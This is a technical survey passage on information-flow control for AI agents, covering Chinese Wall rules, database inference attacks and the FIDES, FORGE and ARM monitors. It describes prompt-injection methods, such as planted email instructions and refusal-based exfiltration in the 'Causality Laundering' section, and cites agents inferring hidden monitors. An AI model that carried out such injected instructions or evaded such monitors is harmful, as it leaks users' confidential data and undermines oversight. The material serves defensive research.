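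The system must therefore enter every sub-agent's reads in Ana's row, so it has to identify whom each sub-agent is working for. The identity and delegation mechanisms surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) are meant to provide this information. Brewer and Nash allow rules about processes only as extra restrictions. These consist of a list of the programs each user may run (A7) and a list of the objects each program may access (A8). The firm could use these lists to keep the assistant out of a file that Ana may open herself.

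Shared memory causes the opposite problem, because one program then carries information between people. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants in which one agent can serve several people. Each person has a separate transcript, but all sessions share a memory made up of facts, daily logs and a search index, and the software adds material from this memory to every request to the model. Health details from a private conversation can therefore surface when a manager asks about scheduling. In the firm, the assistant might save a note while helping Ana with Oil Company-A and load it into a session with Ben, whose row would still show only Oil Company-B and Bank-A.

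One response is to treat the assistant and its memory as a single subject. This fits the formal model in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), where an agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a memory module. But a shared assistant would then have only one row, so once it had read Oil Company-A's file for Ana, A2 would bar it from reading Oil Company-B's for anyone.

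Treating the memory as a collection of objects is more practical. Saved notes carry the labels of their sources, as before, so loading one into a session counts as a read under A2. Ana's sessions may use a note on Oil Company-A, but Ben's may not. Cached search results and stored summaries need the same treatment. A note that draws on both Bank-A and Oil Company-A needs one of Sandhu's combined labels, because the original model assigns every object to one company.

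In this design, "subject" means something different in each rule. A2 applies to Ana, because she still remembers what she read after a session ends. A6 can apply to one session at a time, as in Sandhu's model, because the software can delete the session's context and start again. The language model needs no row as long as nobody trains it on client files.

### How many memories the firm needs

If the firm can't label individual notes, it has to keep separate memories, and T3 gives the minimum number. Each memory counts as part of a subject and may hold information about at most one company from each class. The firm holds data on two oil companies, so it needs at least two memories, one for Oil Company-A and one for Oil Company-B. Either may also hold Bank-A's data.

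T3 counts only what is needed for reading. Under A6, an assistant may update a client's file only if its memory contains no other client's unsanitized data. An assistant that has to both read and update every file therefore needs one memory per client:

- for reading only, the number of companies in the largest class;
- for reading and updating, the total number of companies in all classes.

For the firm, these numbers are two and three. For three classes of three companies, they are three and nine. With three memories, Ana can use the memories for Bank-A and Oil Company-A in separate sessions, while Ben uses those for Bank-A and Oil Company-B. The firm should also assign companies to memories in advance. If the first request determines what each memory holds, every memory may end up with Oil Company-A, as in the example of the five analysts.

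Palumbo and colleagues divide OpenClaw in a similar way. They replace the single agent with four, one each for the user's private affairs, manager, project team and outside client, and give each its own files and search index. They allow four of the twelve routes by which one agent could question another, and a monitor checks each question and answer. When the manager's agent asks about the user's availability, the private agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments. The monitor blocks it, and the second draft states when the user is busy or free without giving reasons. A language model performs this check on the wording, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a disclosure. The walls between the four agents are fixed in advance and do not depend on what anyone has read.

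### What N must record

N must also record reads of files that Ana does not open by name. If a search returns a paragraph from Oil Company-B's file, the system must treat the result as a read of that dataset and apply A2 before the text enters the context. The same applies to text from a tool, a sub-agent or the assistant's memory. Entries in N must also persist after the session ends. Sandhu adds that a user who has learned a company's secrets elsewhere should join the system with a label that reflects them, so a new adviser from a competitor of Oil Company-A should not start with an empty row in N.

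The system has to check a request and update Ana's row in a single step. Otherwise, if two sub-agents ask for the two oil companies' files at the same moment, the system may check both requests before it updates the row, and A2 will permit both.

The model assumes that the user chooses her clients deliberately, as a consultant working without an assistant does, but an assistant may open files that Ana never asked for. Keeping a complete record does not prevent this. Suppose Ana has not yet opened either oil company's file and asks for background on oil prices. If the assistant opens Oil Company-B's file, she can never read Oil Company-A's. An attacker could cause this on purpose by planting an instruction in an email. No confidential information leaks, but Ana loses access to her own client's file. In Sandhu's model, a user's label rises only at her direction. The firm could follow this rule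 by asking Ana to confirm her first access in each class.

### Agents that check earlier calls

Several agent systems from 2026 make permission depend on what has already happened. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a monitor that records the labels of earlier results, the calls that produced them and how much of each quota the agent has used. A policy can allow one email to a particular address, and a failed attempt counts towards the limit. Another type of rule can require a review between reading a file and sending a message.

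Agenra has no conflict-of-interest classes, and its guarantees start from a fresh record for each task. Even if the firm wrote a rule like A2 in Agenra's policy language, Ana could read Oil Company-A's file in one task and Oil Company-B's in the next. A Chinese Wall needs to keep each person's record across tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, records an agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Its policies are logical rules over this graph. One of them implements Bell–LaPadula. Another blocks an email if the recipient is outside the organisation, untrusted text has influenced the agent, and the agent has read sensitive data. Meta's 2025 "Agents Rule of Two" has a similar form. In tests, an agent sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials when its only safeguard was a prompt instruction not to leak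 data, but never did so under FORGE's policies.

A2 would probably be short to write in FORGE's rule language, but the monitor would need more than the events that may have influenced the current request. Two sub-agents working in parallel do not influence each other, so neither one's read is part of the other's causal history, but both reads belong in Ana's row. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) uses history for a narrower purpose, to decide whether earlier successful steps justify a particular argument in a tool call.

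No published agent system appears to implement the Brewer–Nash rules. The closest systems check the history of a task or a chain of influence, but A2 requires checking the history of a person.

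## Multilevel databases: secrets inferred from permitted data

The Chinese Wall separates only those files that the firm has already identified as dangerous to combine. Suppose Ben, who may not read Oil Company-A's file, asks the assistant what Oil Company-A is planning, and the assistant searches only records that he may read. The staff calendar shows that the firm's merger specialists are busy throughout March. The travel log shows that Ana has flown to Aberdeen three times, and a newspaper reports that a drilling company there is looking for a buyer. The assistant replies that Oil Company-A is probably about to buy the drilling company. Ben has learned what the restricted file says even though every permission check passed.

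Multilevel databases attach labels to rows or single entries so that users with different clearances can query the same tables. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues define the inference problem as users deducing higher-level information from lower-level data they can see. Following Lunt (1989), they define the aggregation problem as a collection deserving a higher label than any item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveys the later research.

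Ben didn't need a covert channel, because all his evidence was already at his own level. He could have made the same deduction even if nobody had typed the takeover plan into a computer.

Some inferences are certain and others only make a secret more likely. Denning and Morgenstern measured the difference using information theory. Let H(*y*) be a reader's uncertainty about the secret *y*, and Hₓ(*y*) the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows *x*. Then

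INFER(*x* → *y*) = (H(*y*) − Hₓ(*y*)) / H(*y*).

A value of 0 means that *x* reveals nothing about *y*, and 1 means that it reveals *y* completely. If Ben thinks four companies are equally likely targets, his uncertainty is two bits. If the calendar and travel log rule out two of them, one bit remains and the value is 0.5. Denning and Morgenstern saw two serious drawbacks. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate, and the measure ignores how much work the deduction takes. For example, most encrypted messages would count as public under this measure, because a reader could try every key.

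### Why the join misses both problems

Taint tracking labels the assistant's answer with the join of its sources' labels. Both advisers may read the calendar and the travel log, and the newspaper is public, so the join is {Ana, Ben} and the system delivers the answer. This is correct by the standards of information-flow control. Even noninterference holds, since the assistant would have given the same answer if Oil Company-A's file had been empty.

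Aggregation defeats the join for a simpler reason. Combining two items with the same label gives that label again:

L ⊔ L = L

A thousand unclassified telephone entries therefore make an unclassified book, and no choice of lattice can change that.

Labels work better when a collection mixes different kinds of item. An employer may consider a list of names and a list of salaries harmless separately but want to hide who earns what. If the two lists have different labels, the lattice can give the pair a join that few people are cleared to read, much as Sandhu's lattice puts data on both oil companies at the top. Ashby and colleagues call this case data association and think database design can control it. They call the telephone-book case cardinal aggregation, a term from Hinke (1988), and report that finding effective mechanisms to control it was still a research problem.

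Some researchers thought cardinal aggregation policies were unsound in principle. It is unclear whether the telephone book's classification protects the agency's size, the strength of one department or the names of particular employees, and each of these secrets would need a different limit. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, argued that owners should be able to specify the secrets at risk, so that a system can control how much it discloses about each one.

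### Cover stories in SeaView

A database can also reveal a secret by rejecting new data. Most tables have a key, a column whose value must be different in every row. Suppose Ana has a project called Heron, and Ben, who cannot see her row, tries to create another project called Heron. If the database rejects the name as taken, he learns that a hidden project exists.

SeaView, a multilevel database that SRI International designed in the late 1980s, avoided this through polyinstantiation, which allows several rows to have the same key if their labels differ. The database accepts Ben's row and keeps Ana's.

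| Project | Purpose | Who may read the row |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Takeover bid | Ana |
| Heron | Market research | Ana, Ben |

The same problem arises if Ben's row exists first and Ana then wants to record the takeover. The database could refuse her, which would stop her doing her work, or overwrite Ben's row, which he would notice. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a set of lecture slides, rejects both options, and the database adds a second row instead.

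Ana can also write the lower row herself as a cover story, a false entry that hides the existence of the true one. If Ben then looks up Heron, he finds an ordinary project rather than a refusal from which he could infer a secret. However, the database now holds a statement that its owner knows is false, and Ben may rely on it.

Language models make cover stories harder to maintain because they can check them against everything else the reader can find. A person who looks up Heron sees one plausible row, but an assistant can compare that row with the calendar, the travel log and the newspaper, and may notice that the project involves merger specialists, whom market research rarely needs. For Ana, who may read both rows, the risk is that her assistant blends them. Software can prevent this by passing on only the row with the highest label that she may read, instead of relying on the model to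 choose.

### Subtracting permitted totals

A statistical database answers queries about groups but hides individual records. Its query program is allowed to declassify confidential data, which means deliberately lowering its label. For example, it can read confidential salaries and release a public total. The obvious precaution is to refuse totals for very small groups and for groups that include nearly everyone, since a user could subtract such a total from the total for the whole database to get the total for the few people left out.

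Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that this precaution almost always fails. Their example is a university college with twelve members, whose database answers only questions about groups of two to ten people. An outsider knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants her salary. The database would refuse a question about female computer science professors because Dodd is the only one, so the outsider asks about two larger groups.

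| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference | 1 | $15,000 |

Both questions are permitted, and the subtraction gives Dodd's salary. The second group is called a tracker.

That tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. Here the group of all men will do. The outsider first adds the totals for men and women to get the total payroll, $194,000. He then asks for the total salary of everyone who is a man *or* a female computer science professor, which is $119,000, and of everyone who is a woman *or* a female computer science professor, which is $90,000. These two groups include Dodd twice and everybody else once, so

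$119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. If a database of *n* records refuses queries about groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*, any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people is a general tracker. One must exist if the database has at least 4*k* records and at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable kinds of people. Denning and colleagues also describe a method with two trackers that can work until the minimum reaches a third of the database, by which point few useful statistics are left. Finding a tracker is usually easy. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics identified 98 of 100 randomly chosen records, so someone who knew ten facts about a patient could find a tracker within 1,024 queries.

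They concluded that a database cannot give exact statistics on arbitrary groups and also keep every record secret. Adding random errors to the data or the answers, for example, sacrifices exactness to help protect the records. The same limit applies to an office assistant that is allowed to report salary totals but not individual salaries. Its user doesn't need to know the algebra, because the assistant can choose the groups and subtract the totals.

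### Why refusals leak

The attack succeeds because the database judges each question on its own. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton studied in *Secure Databases* how hard it is to protect a database against a user who combines the answers to a series of questions. An auditor can try to protect the database by keeping a record of past answers. Shmatikov explains in *Query Auditing* that an offline auditor checks the record afterwards to see whether the answers revealed anything forbidden. An online auditor checks each new question against the record and refuses it if the answer would complete a forbidden deduction.

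What the answers reveal depends on what the user already knows about the data. Shmatikov gives three totals over four hidden numbers:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1, *x* + *z* = 1

If the numbers can take any value, there are many solutions and every number remains secret. If each number must be 0 or 1, the only solution is *x* = *y* = 0 and *z* = *w* = 1. An auditor that doesn't account for this restriction would approve all three totals.

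Another weakness of online auditing is that a refusal can reveal the data it was meant to protect. Suppose a user asks for the sum of three numbers and learns that it is 15. He then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest number can't be less than 5, and if it were more than 5, the auditor would have answered, because the user could not tell which of the three it was. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that the largest is exactly 5, which makes all three numbers 5.

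Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing*. A simulatable auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without consulting the answer it may have to withhold. The user has the same information and could predict the decision, so he learns nothing new about the data from a refusal. In the example, the auditor sees that 5, 5 and 5 is one way to make 15 and refuses to give the largest number whatever the three numbers are. It therefore withholds some harmless answers, such as the largest number when the three are 2, 4 and 9. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* extends protection against leaks through refusals to cover mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other queries.

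The same test applies to an assistant's refusals. Suppose the firm installs a filter that has access to Oil Company-A's file and blocks any answer that might reveal the takeover. Ben can ask about each possible target in turn and identify the right one by which question is blocked. A filter that blocks every question about Oil Company-A's acquisitions, whether or not the company has any planned, does not reveal the target. Refusals based on labels are also safe in this way, as long as the user is allowed to know the labels and that the file exists.

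### Denials in tool-calling agents

An agent can use what it learns from a refusal, and *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. An injected instruction tells an agent to read a protected file, and the security software blocks the call. The agent concludes that the file exists and emails that fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so a system that labels only the results of successful calls does not flag it. In other versions, the agent probes many files and reports the pattern of refusals, or passes the result through a harmless tool such as a calculator before sending it.

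Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), sits between the agent and its tools. It keeps a graph of calls, returned data, individual fields within those data, and refused calls. When it refuses a call, it links the refusal to the agent's next call, because the refusal may have influenced that call. Before allowing a call, ARM follows the links backwards and blocks the call if they lead to a refusal or to data from a source below a set level of trust. These checks use fixed rules and no language model.

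In the evaluation, ARM faced three attacks, alongside a simpler monitor that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session.

- The agent tries to read a password file, meets a refusal and emails the words "shadow file exists".
- The agent passes text from an untrusted email through a formatting tool and sends out the result.
- The agent sends a message to an untrusted address stored in an otherwise trusted contact record.

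ARM blocked all three and the simpler monitor blocked none. Each check took less than a millisecond. The blocking results are weak evidence of practical value, because Chinaei wrote each scenario to require a feature that the simpler monitor lacked. The tests used no language model and did not measure how often ARM blocks legitimate work.

The password example also doesn't show a leak, because ARM's refusal to read the file doesn't reveal whether the file exists. ARM refuses because the path matches a list of sensitive paths, and it checks that list before the request reaches the file system. It would refuse even on a computer without the file, so the refusal reveals only the blocking rule. A leak would require error messages that distinguish a forbidden file from a missing one, and noninterference already rules out such messages.

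Linking a refusal only to the next call is a crude rule. Chinaei acknowledges that it can block harmless calls and miss attacks delayed by several steps. Taken literally, the published algorithm could also halt the whole session after a single refusal, because ARM records the blocked call as a new refusal, links that to the following call and blocks it too. The prototype may behave differently, since blocking every later call would also stop the delayed attacks that ARM is said to miss.

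Some evidence suggests that real models learn from refusals. Chinaei cites work by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio (2026), in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that a hidden monitor was watching them.

### Readers with outside knowledge

Most database research on inference considered only deductions from information in the database to other information in the database, a limit that Ashby and colleagues call a closed-world assumption. That information includes stored values, column names, statistics, and the absence or disappearance of a record. The assumption leaves out specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense, all of which a real adversary would use. Lipton and Wong (1984) had already warned that expert users could see relationships in the data that the database's managers did not know about, and that others could draw conclusions from commonly known facts.

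Language models bring this kind of knowledge to every query. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, ranked the right answer first about 85% of the time. It inferred that one user lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting to make a hook turn, an unusual traffic manoeuvre. No label on the comment would have shown this risk, because the connection between the manoeuvre and the city was in the model's weights. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) later built a set of synthetic profiles so that others could run such tests without real people's data. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 2023 result is weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

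The experiment also shows why it matters that Denning and Morgenstern's measure ignores effort. A patient investigator could have worked out where the Reddit user lived, and Ben could have inferred the takeover from the calendar and travel log. Many organisations have in effect relied on nobody making that effort. An assistant that searches every permitted record in response to one question removes that protection, even though the permissions stay the same.

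Dividing data among several agents does not necessarily prevent a questioner from inferring a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests groups of agents whose replies look harmless individually but reveal a secret when combined. Agents that only reasoned step by step before replying blocked about 39% of the sensitive requests. Agents that also considered what the questioner might do with their replies blocked up to 97%, but they completed fewer harmless tasks. Agents that shared a record of the exchange and voted on whether to reply best balanced blocking sensitive requests with completing harmless tasks. The shared record serves as an auditor's log, which an agent that sees only its own replies cannot keep alone.

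### Database controls around a language model

Designers of multilevel databases tried to find inferences before anyone ran a query. Hinke's 1988 method represents the data as a graph, with things as nodes and relationships as links, and looks for a second path between two nodes whose connection is secret. In the firm, the search would find the permitted path from Oil Company-A to Ana to her flights to Aberdeen. The designer could then break the path by restricting the travel log. Ashby and colleagues note that relabelling has limits, because some facts are already public (the firm cannot restrict the newspaper, for example) and raising one label can make new inferences possible.

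Marks (1994) found a way to allow for some outside knowledge. Even if a chain of reasoning from low-level data to a secret passes through facts that the database lacks, the database can check whether the data imply the secret in every stored case. If they do, some chain may connect them. If there are counterexamples, no certain deduction can. The test works only when both the low-level data and the secret are in the database, and a counterexample does not rule out a good guess. If merger specialists' calendars fill up before nine takeovers out of ten, Marks's test finds no implication, but Ben still learns a lot from a full calendar.

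A language model can help with the search. Lipton and Wong recommended that security managers use expert systems, programs that reason with specialist knowledge, to anticipate such inferences. The firm could do the same by giving a model only Ben's permitted records and asking it what Oil Company-A is planning. A correct answer would expose a dangerous combination that nobody had listed, but a wrong one would be weak evidence that the records are safe, since a better model or a differently worded question might succeed. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* describes the general problem as NP-complete even in conventional databases, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, and the project does not try to detect every inference.

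Once the firm knows about a combination, it can give that combination its own label. Software that controls what enters the assistant's context can detect when the calendar and Ana's travel log are both present and label the result {Ana}, even though the join would be {Ana, Ben}. Monitors such as FORGE already check rules of this kind, which are based on recorded events. As with the Chinese Wall, Ben's record has to be kept from one session to the next.

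Limits on quantity carry over less well. The firm can cap the number of telephone entries each person retrieves, but it must count entries rather than requests, because one summary may draw on hundreds of entries. Two people can also pool their allowances. Clifton (2000), in *Using Sample Size to Limit Exposure to Data Mining*, proposed releasing so few records that data-mining software cannot learn reliable patterns from them. That reasoning fails if the reader has already learned the patterns elsewhere. For example, a pretrained model placed a Reddit user in Melbourne from a single comment.

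*Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* sets a stricter standard for databases than preventing exact reconstruction. Under this standard, called full deniability, answers must reveal nothing about the sensitive data. The method relies on known dependencies between data items. To apply it to an assistant, somebody would have to list every dependency the model might have learned in training, which nobody can do.

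A checker would have to compare the assistant's answer with the secret to recognise an inference that no designer listed. Its refusals would then depend on the secret and could reveal it, like those of the takeover filter. The firm can instead run the checker offline, as an auditor that reports to a compliance officer. Ben then sees no refusals and learns nothing from the checker, but the firm finds out about the leak only after it has happened.

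## FIDES: label tracking around an agent

A compiler can check an ordinary program in advance, but an agent has no fixed list of steps to check. Its model chooses each tool call after receiving the results of earlier ones, so software has to track the labels while the agent works. In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a planner that does this. They designed it mainly to stop indirect prompt injection, but it also tracks who may read each piece of data, so the firm could try to use it to keep Oil Company-A's information from Ben.

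### The labelled planning loop

FIDES separates the planner from the planning loop, the software that carries out the planner's decisions. At each turn, the loop passes the latest message to the planner, which chooses the next action. The loop is conventional code, so text in an email cannot change how it works.

Every message, action, tool argument and stored item has a label with an integrity part and a confidentiality part. The loop handles these labels as follows:

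- When the model responds, the response gets the join of the labels on everything in the query, which means the whole conversation history and the list of tools.
- Before running a tool, the loop checks the call against a security policy. If the call fails, the tool does not run.
- When a tool returns a result, the result gets the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on all stored data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have changed gets the same label.

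Each tool call has its own label, separate from those of its arguments, because the model's decision to make the call can depend on something it has read. Results are handled correctly only if someone has correctly listed what each tool may read and change. Costa and colleagues wrap each tool in a small function that labels the tool's output, either as a whole or field by field.

With the simplest planner, the history has a single label that can only rise, like Bell's current level with integrity added. Other researchers have looked for narrower labels for model outputs. The loop could use them, but Costa and colleagues leave them out for simplicity.

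### Two policies

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trusted-action policy covers tools with serious effects, such as making a payment. It permits a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-readers policy covers tools that send data somewhere. If *S* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set of people who will receive them, the policy requires

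*R* ⊆ *S*.

If a system enforces only the permitted-readers policy, a stranger's email can still trick the assistant into sending messages, but only to people who may already read the contents. The trusted-action policy prevents a stranger from triggering an email, but on its own it allows a call from a trusted context to send anything to anyone. Costa and colleagues see using the trusted-action policy alone as a form of robust declassification, in which a system releases secrets only in circumstances that an attacker cannot influence. A system can also require both policies at once.

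In the FIDES tests, tools that send email or messages had to satisfy only one of the two policies, trusted context or permitted readers. That suits an assistant whose main threat is an outside attacker, but it would not maintain the wall between the oil companies. Suppose Ana's assistant has read only the firm's own trusted files and addresses a summary of Oil Company-A's file to Ben by mistake. The permitted-readers check fails, but the email still goes out because the context is trusted. To prevent this, the firm would have to apply the permitted-readers policy without exception.

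FIDES also doesn't check the final answer to the user, because Costa and colleagues treat answers as harmless. That assumption is reasonable if the assistant can open only files that its user may read. But the firm's assistant can search every client's file, so the loop would need to compare the answer's label with the name of the person asking. The design allows this check because the loop can apply a policy to any action the planner returns.

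### Hiding results in variables

FIDES can prevent a session's label from rising by keeping restricted text out of the model's context. When a tool returns data whose label is not at or below the context's label, the planner stores the data in its own memory and shows the model only a variable name. It can hide single fields, so the model may see an email's date but not its body. The model can use the variable name as an argument in a later tool call. Just before the policy check, FIDES replaces the name with the stored data, which keeps its original label.

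Suppose Ana asks the assistant to save Oil Company-A's latest report to her private folder and then email Ben the date of the next meeting with Bank-A. Under the rising-label version of Bell–LaPadula, the assistant would have to send the email first. In FIDES, the report goes into a variable labelled {Ana}, and the model sees only the variable's name. The context keeps the label {Ana, Ben}, so the assistant can still email Ben. If it tries to include the report in that email, the permitted-readers check fails because the variable's label excludes Ben.

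Labeling each argument separately also allows more precise integrity policies. For example, the policy for a messaging tool can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text, so the assistant may send a colleague the results of a web search.

A variable hides its contents but may reveal that they exist. In one test, a user asked the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Without seeing any messages, the model counted the variables that stood in for them and chose a channel that had none. Counting was useful here, but the number of messages from Oil Company-A in a given week might reveal that a deal was close. The label on a list therefore has to account for its length as well as its items.

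### The quarantined model and the lattice of types

If Ana wants a summary, some model has to read the text. The planner could use a tool called inspect, which copies a variable's contents into the context and raises the context's label. Or it can send a question and some variables to a quarantined model, which has no tools and writes its answer into a new variable. The quarantined model comes from Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern. If an email contains an instruction to forward Ana's mailbox, the quarantined model can't carry it out. At worst, an attacker can make it write a bad answer, such as an empty summary.

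The answer's label is the join of the labels on the context and on the variables in the question. The planner can pass an answer such as a summary to another tool without reading it, but it has to read the answer when the next step depends on it. FIDES therefore lets the planner specify an output schema, such as true or false, or one choice from a short list. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by stopping the model from generating any token that would break it.

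Costa and colleagues add the type of the answer to its label. They order types by how much information each can carry:

Boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ text.

A full label is now a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type, and

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

A true-or-false answer about a stranger's email gets the label ((untrusted, public), Boolean). A policy may let such an answer, but not untrusted text, influence a payment because the stranger controls only one bit. Policies can treat secrets the same way and release a Boolean from a restricted file but not a paragraph. Releasing the Boolean is declassification, since even one bit may reveal, for example, whether a takeover is planned.

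The types also don't track how much information accumulates across answers. The join of two Booleans is a Boolean, so twenty yes-or-no answers have the same label as one, although together they can carry twenty bits. Labels in multilevel databases failed to control aggregation for the same reason. A system that releases narrow answers therefore needs to count them as well as label them.

### A meeting request, step by step

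An example from Costa and colleagues shows how these parts work together. Ana asks the assistant to read her three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Suppose two of the emails come from Oil Company-A and have the label {Ana}, and the third comes from a stranger. FIDES treats the text of all three as untrusted.

| Step | Planner's request | Result | What the planner's model sees |
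|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read three emails | Text stored in E: untrusted, {Ana} | The name E |
| 2 | Ask the quarantined model whether E contains a meeting request | Answer stored in Q: untrusted, {Ana}, Boolean | The name Q |
| 3 | Inspect Q | The context takes on Q's label | "True" |
| 4 | Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants | Details stored in D: untrusted, {Ana}, text | The name D |
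| 5 | Create an event from D | The software inserts the details and checks the policy | Confirmation or refusal |

If the answer at step 3 is "false", the planner stops. If it is "true", the strict trusted-action policy blocks step 5, because the context now contains an untrusted bit. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy for Booleans, which are unlikely to carry a working prompt injection. The details in D are untrusted too, so to allow step 5 the policy must also ignore the integrity of the arguments, as the version in their tests did.

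An attacker could exploit that version of the policy because the quarantined model reads all three emails together at step 4. The stranger's email could contain an instruction to copy a figure from Oil Company-A's email into the event's title and list the stranger as a participant. The permitted-readers policy would block this, since D has the label {Ana} and the invitation would go to the stranger. But in the tests, a calendar call had to satisfy only one of the two policies, so if the system counts the call as trusted despite the Boolean, the stranger receives the figure. The firm could reduce the risk by asking about each email separately, or remove it by always requiring the permitted-readers policy.

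Even if the event is correct, anyone who can see that Ana is busy on Friday can infer that one of her emails may have asked for a meeting.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues state that the labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what the agent's choice of actions reveals. They define it over a datastore, which is everything the tools can read or change, such as files, mailboxes and calendars. Each entry is either public or secret, and an attacker sees every change to a public entry.

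Run the agent on a datastore *d*₁ and record its tool calls. Let *g* be the combined effect of those calls, so that *g*(*d*) is what they would leave behind if they started from *d*. Explicit secrecy requires that for every datastore *d*₂ with the same public entries as *d*₁,

*g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) have the same public entries.

The test for explicit secrecy replays one fixed list of calls on different secrets. A test for noninterference would rerun the agent on each secret and let it choose different calls. In the earlier example, the assistant emails Ben only when Oil Company-A's file mentions a takeover. Replaying the recorded email with a different file sends Ben the same email, so explicit secrecy holds. Noninterference fails because an agent that read a file that didn't mention a takeover would have sent nothing.

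The loop can be stricter than this definition. If the model reads the file and then writes the email itself, the text gets the label {Ana} and the permitted-readers policy blocks it. The leak returns if the model reads the file and only decides whether to forward a stored note that Ben may read. The policy checks the label on the note, not the label on the decision to send it, so the note goes out and Ben can learn something about the file from the note's arrival.

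Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive. They say it would essentially mean banning any tool that may change public data once the agent has used a tool that may read secrets. Bell–LaPadula imposes roughly this restriction on untrusted subjects. A later project, LLMbda, proves noninterference for agent programs.

The paper defines explicit secrecy but does not prove that the labelled loop satisfies it. It proves only a supporting lemma, that replaying the recorded calls on the original data gives the original result. The definition counts the conversation and the planner's variables as part of the program rather than as data, so the recorded calls have their arguments already filled in. If the agent reads the name of the takeover target and types it into an email to Ben, the replay sends that same name whatever the file now contains. Under a literal reading of the definition,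 this is not a leak, although the agent has copied the secret word for word. The permitted-readers policy would block this email, so the flaw is in the definition and not in the mechanism. A proof would need a definition that treats the conversation as data. It would also have to handle changing labels, because the current definition gives each stored item a fixed label while the loop relabels items as it runs.

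The definition also assumes that the model is a deterministic function, so applying it to a real model requires fixing the random draws, as with noninterference. The definition does not cover timing or the size of network messages.

A simpler guarantee follows directly from the algorithm, which runs no tool unless the labels on the call satisfy the policy. This holds for any model, however unpredictable, because conventional code checks the labels. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, a correct account of what each tool reads and changes, and a policy without unwanted exceptions.

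The paper by Costa and colleagues does not appear to have a later version that proves more. In August 2026, its Microsoft Research page still listed only the preprint. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes its agent's guarantees as provable but adds no theorem about explicit secrecy.

### The AgentDojo tests

The evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any injection task targeted it. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. Most tests ran on GPT-4o, which newer models had long overtaken by 2026, so the scores are best read as results from 2025.

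Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner. FIDES without policies still allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting an untrusted variable and then acting on its contents. Another defence, which asked the model at the start to discard tools it would not need, allowed 20. No injections succeeded against any planner when policies were enabled.

These numbers come from the team's own review of the benchmark's scores. AgentDojo had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. The team excluded cases where the benchmark had scored a blocked call as a success or where the policy allowed the action by design. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular destination. FIDES marks such text as untrusted but doesn't block it. The zero therefore covers only forbidden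 tool calls, and a user could still receive a manipulated answer.

The policies made some tasks impossible. The table shows the percentage of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Basic, no policies (GPT-4o) | Basic, with policies (GPT-4o) | FIDES, with policies (GPT-4o) | FIDES, with policies (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
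| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

In three of the four environments, hiding data in variables recovered some of the task completion lost to the policies. The exception was travel, where many tools could run in an untrusted context. The basic planner therefore lost nothing there, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used them better. In banking and Slack, over 40% of the tasks required the planner to choose its next step from data it had retrieved, compared with 5% in the office environment. A typical banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to block if anyone could have written the file.

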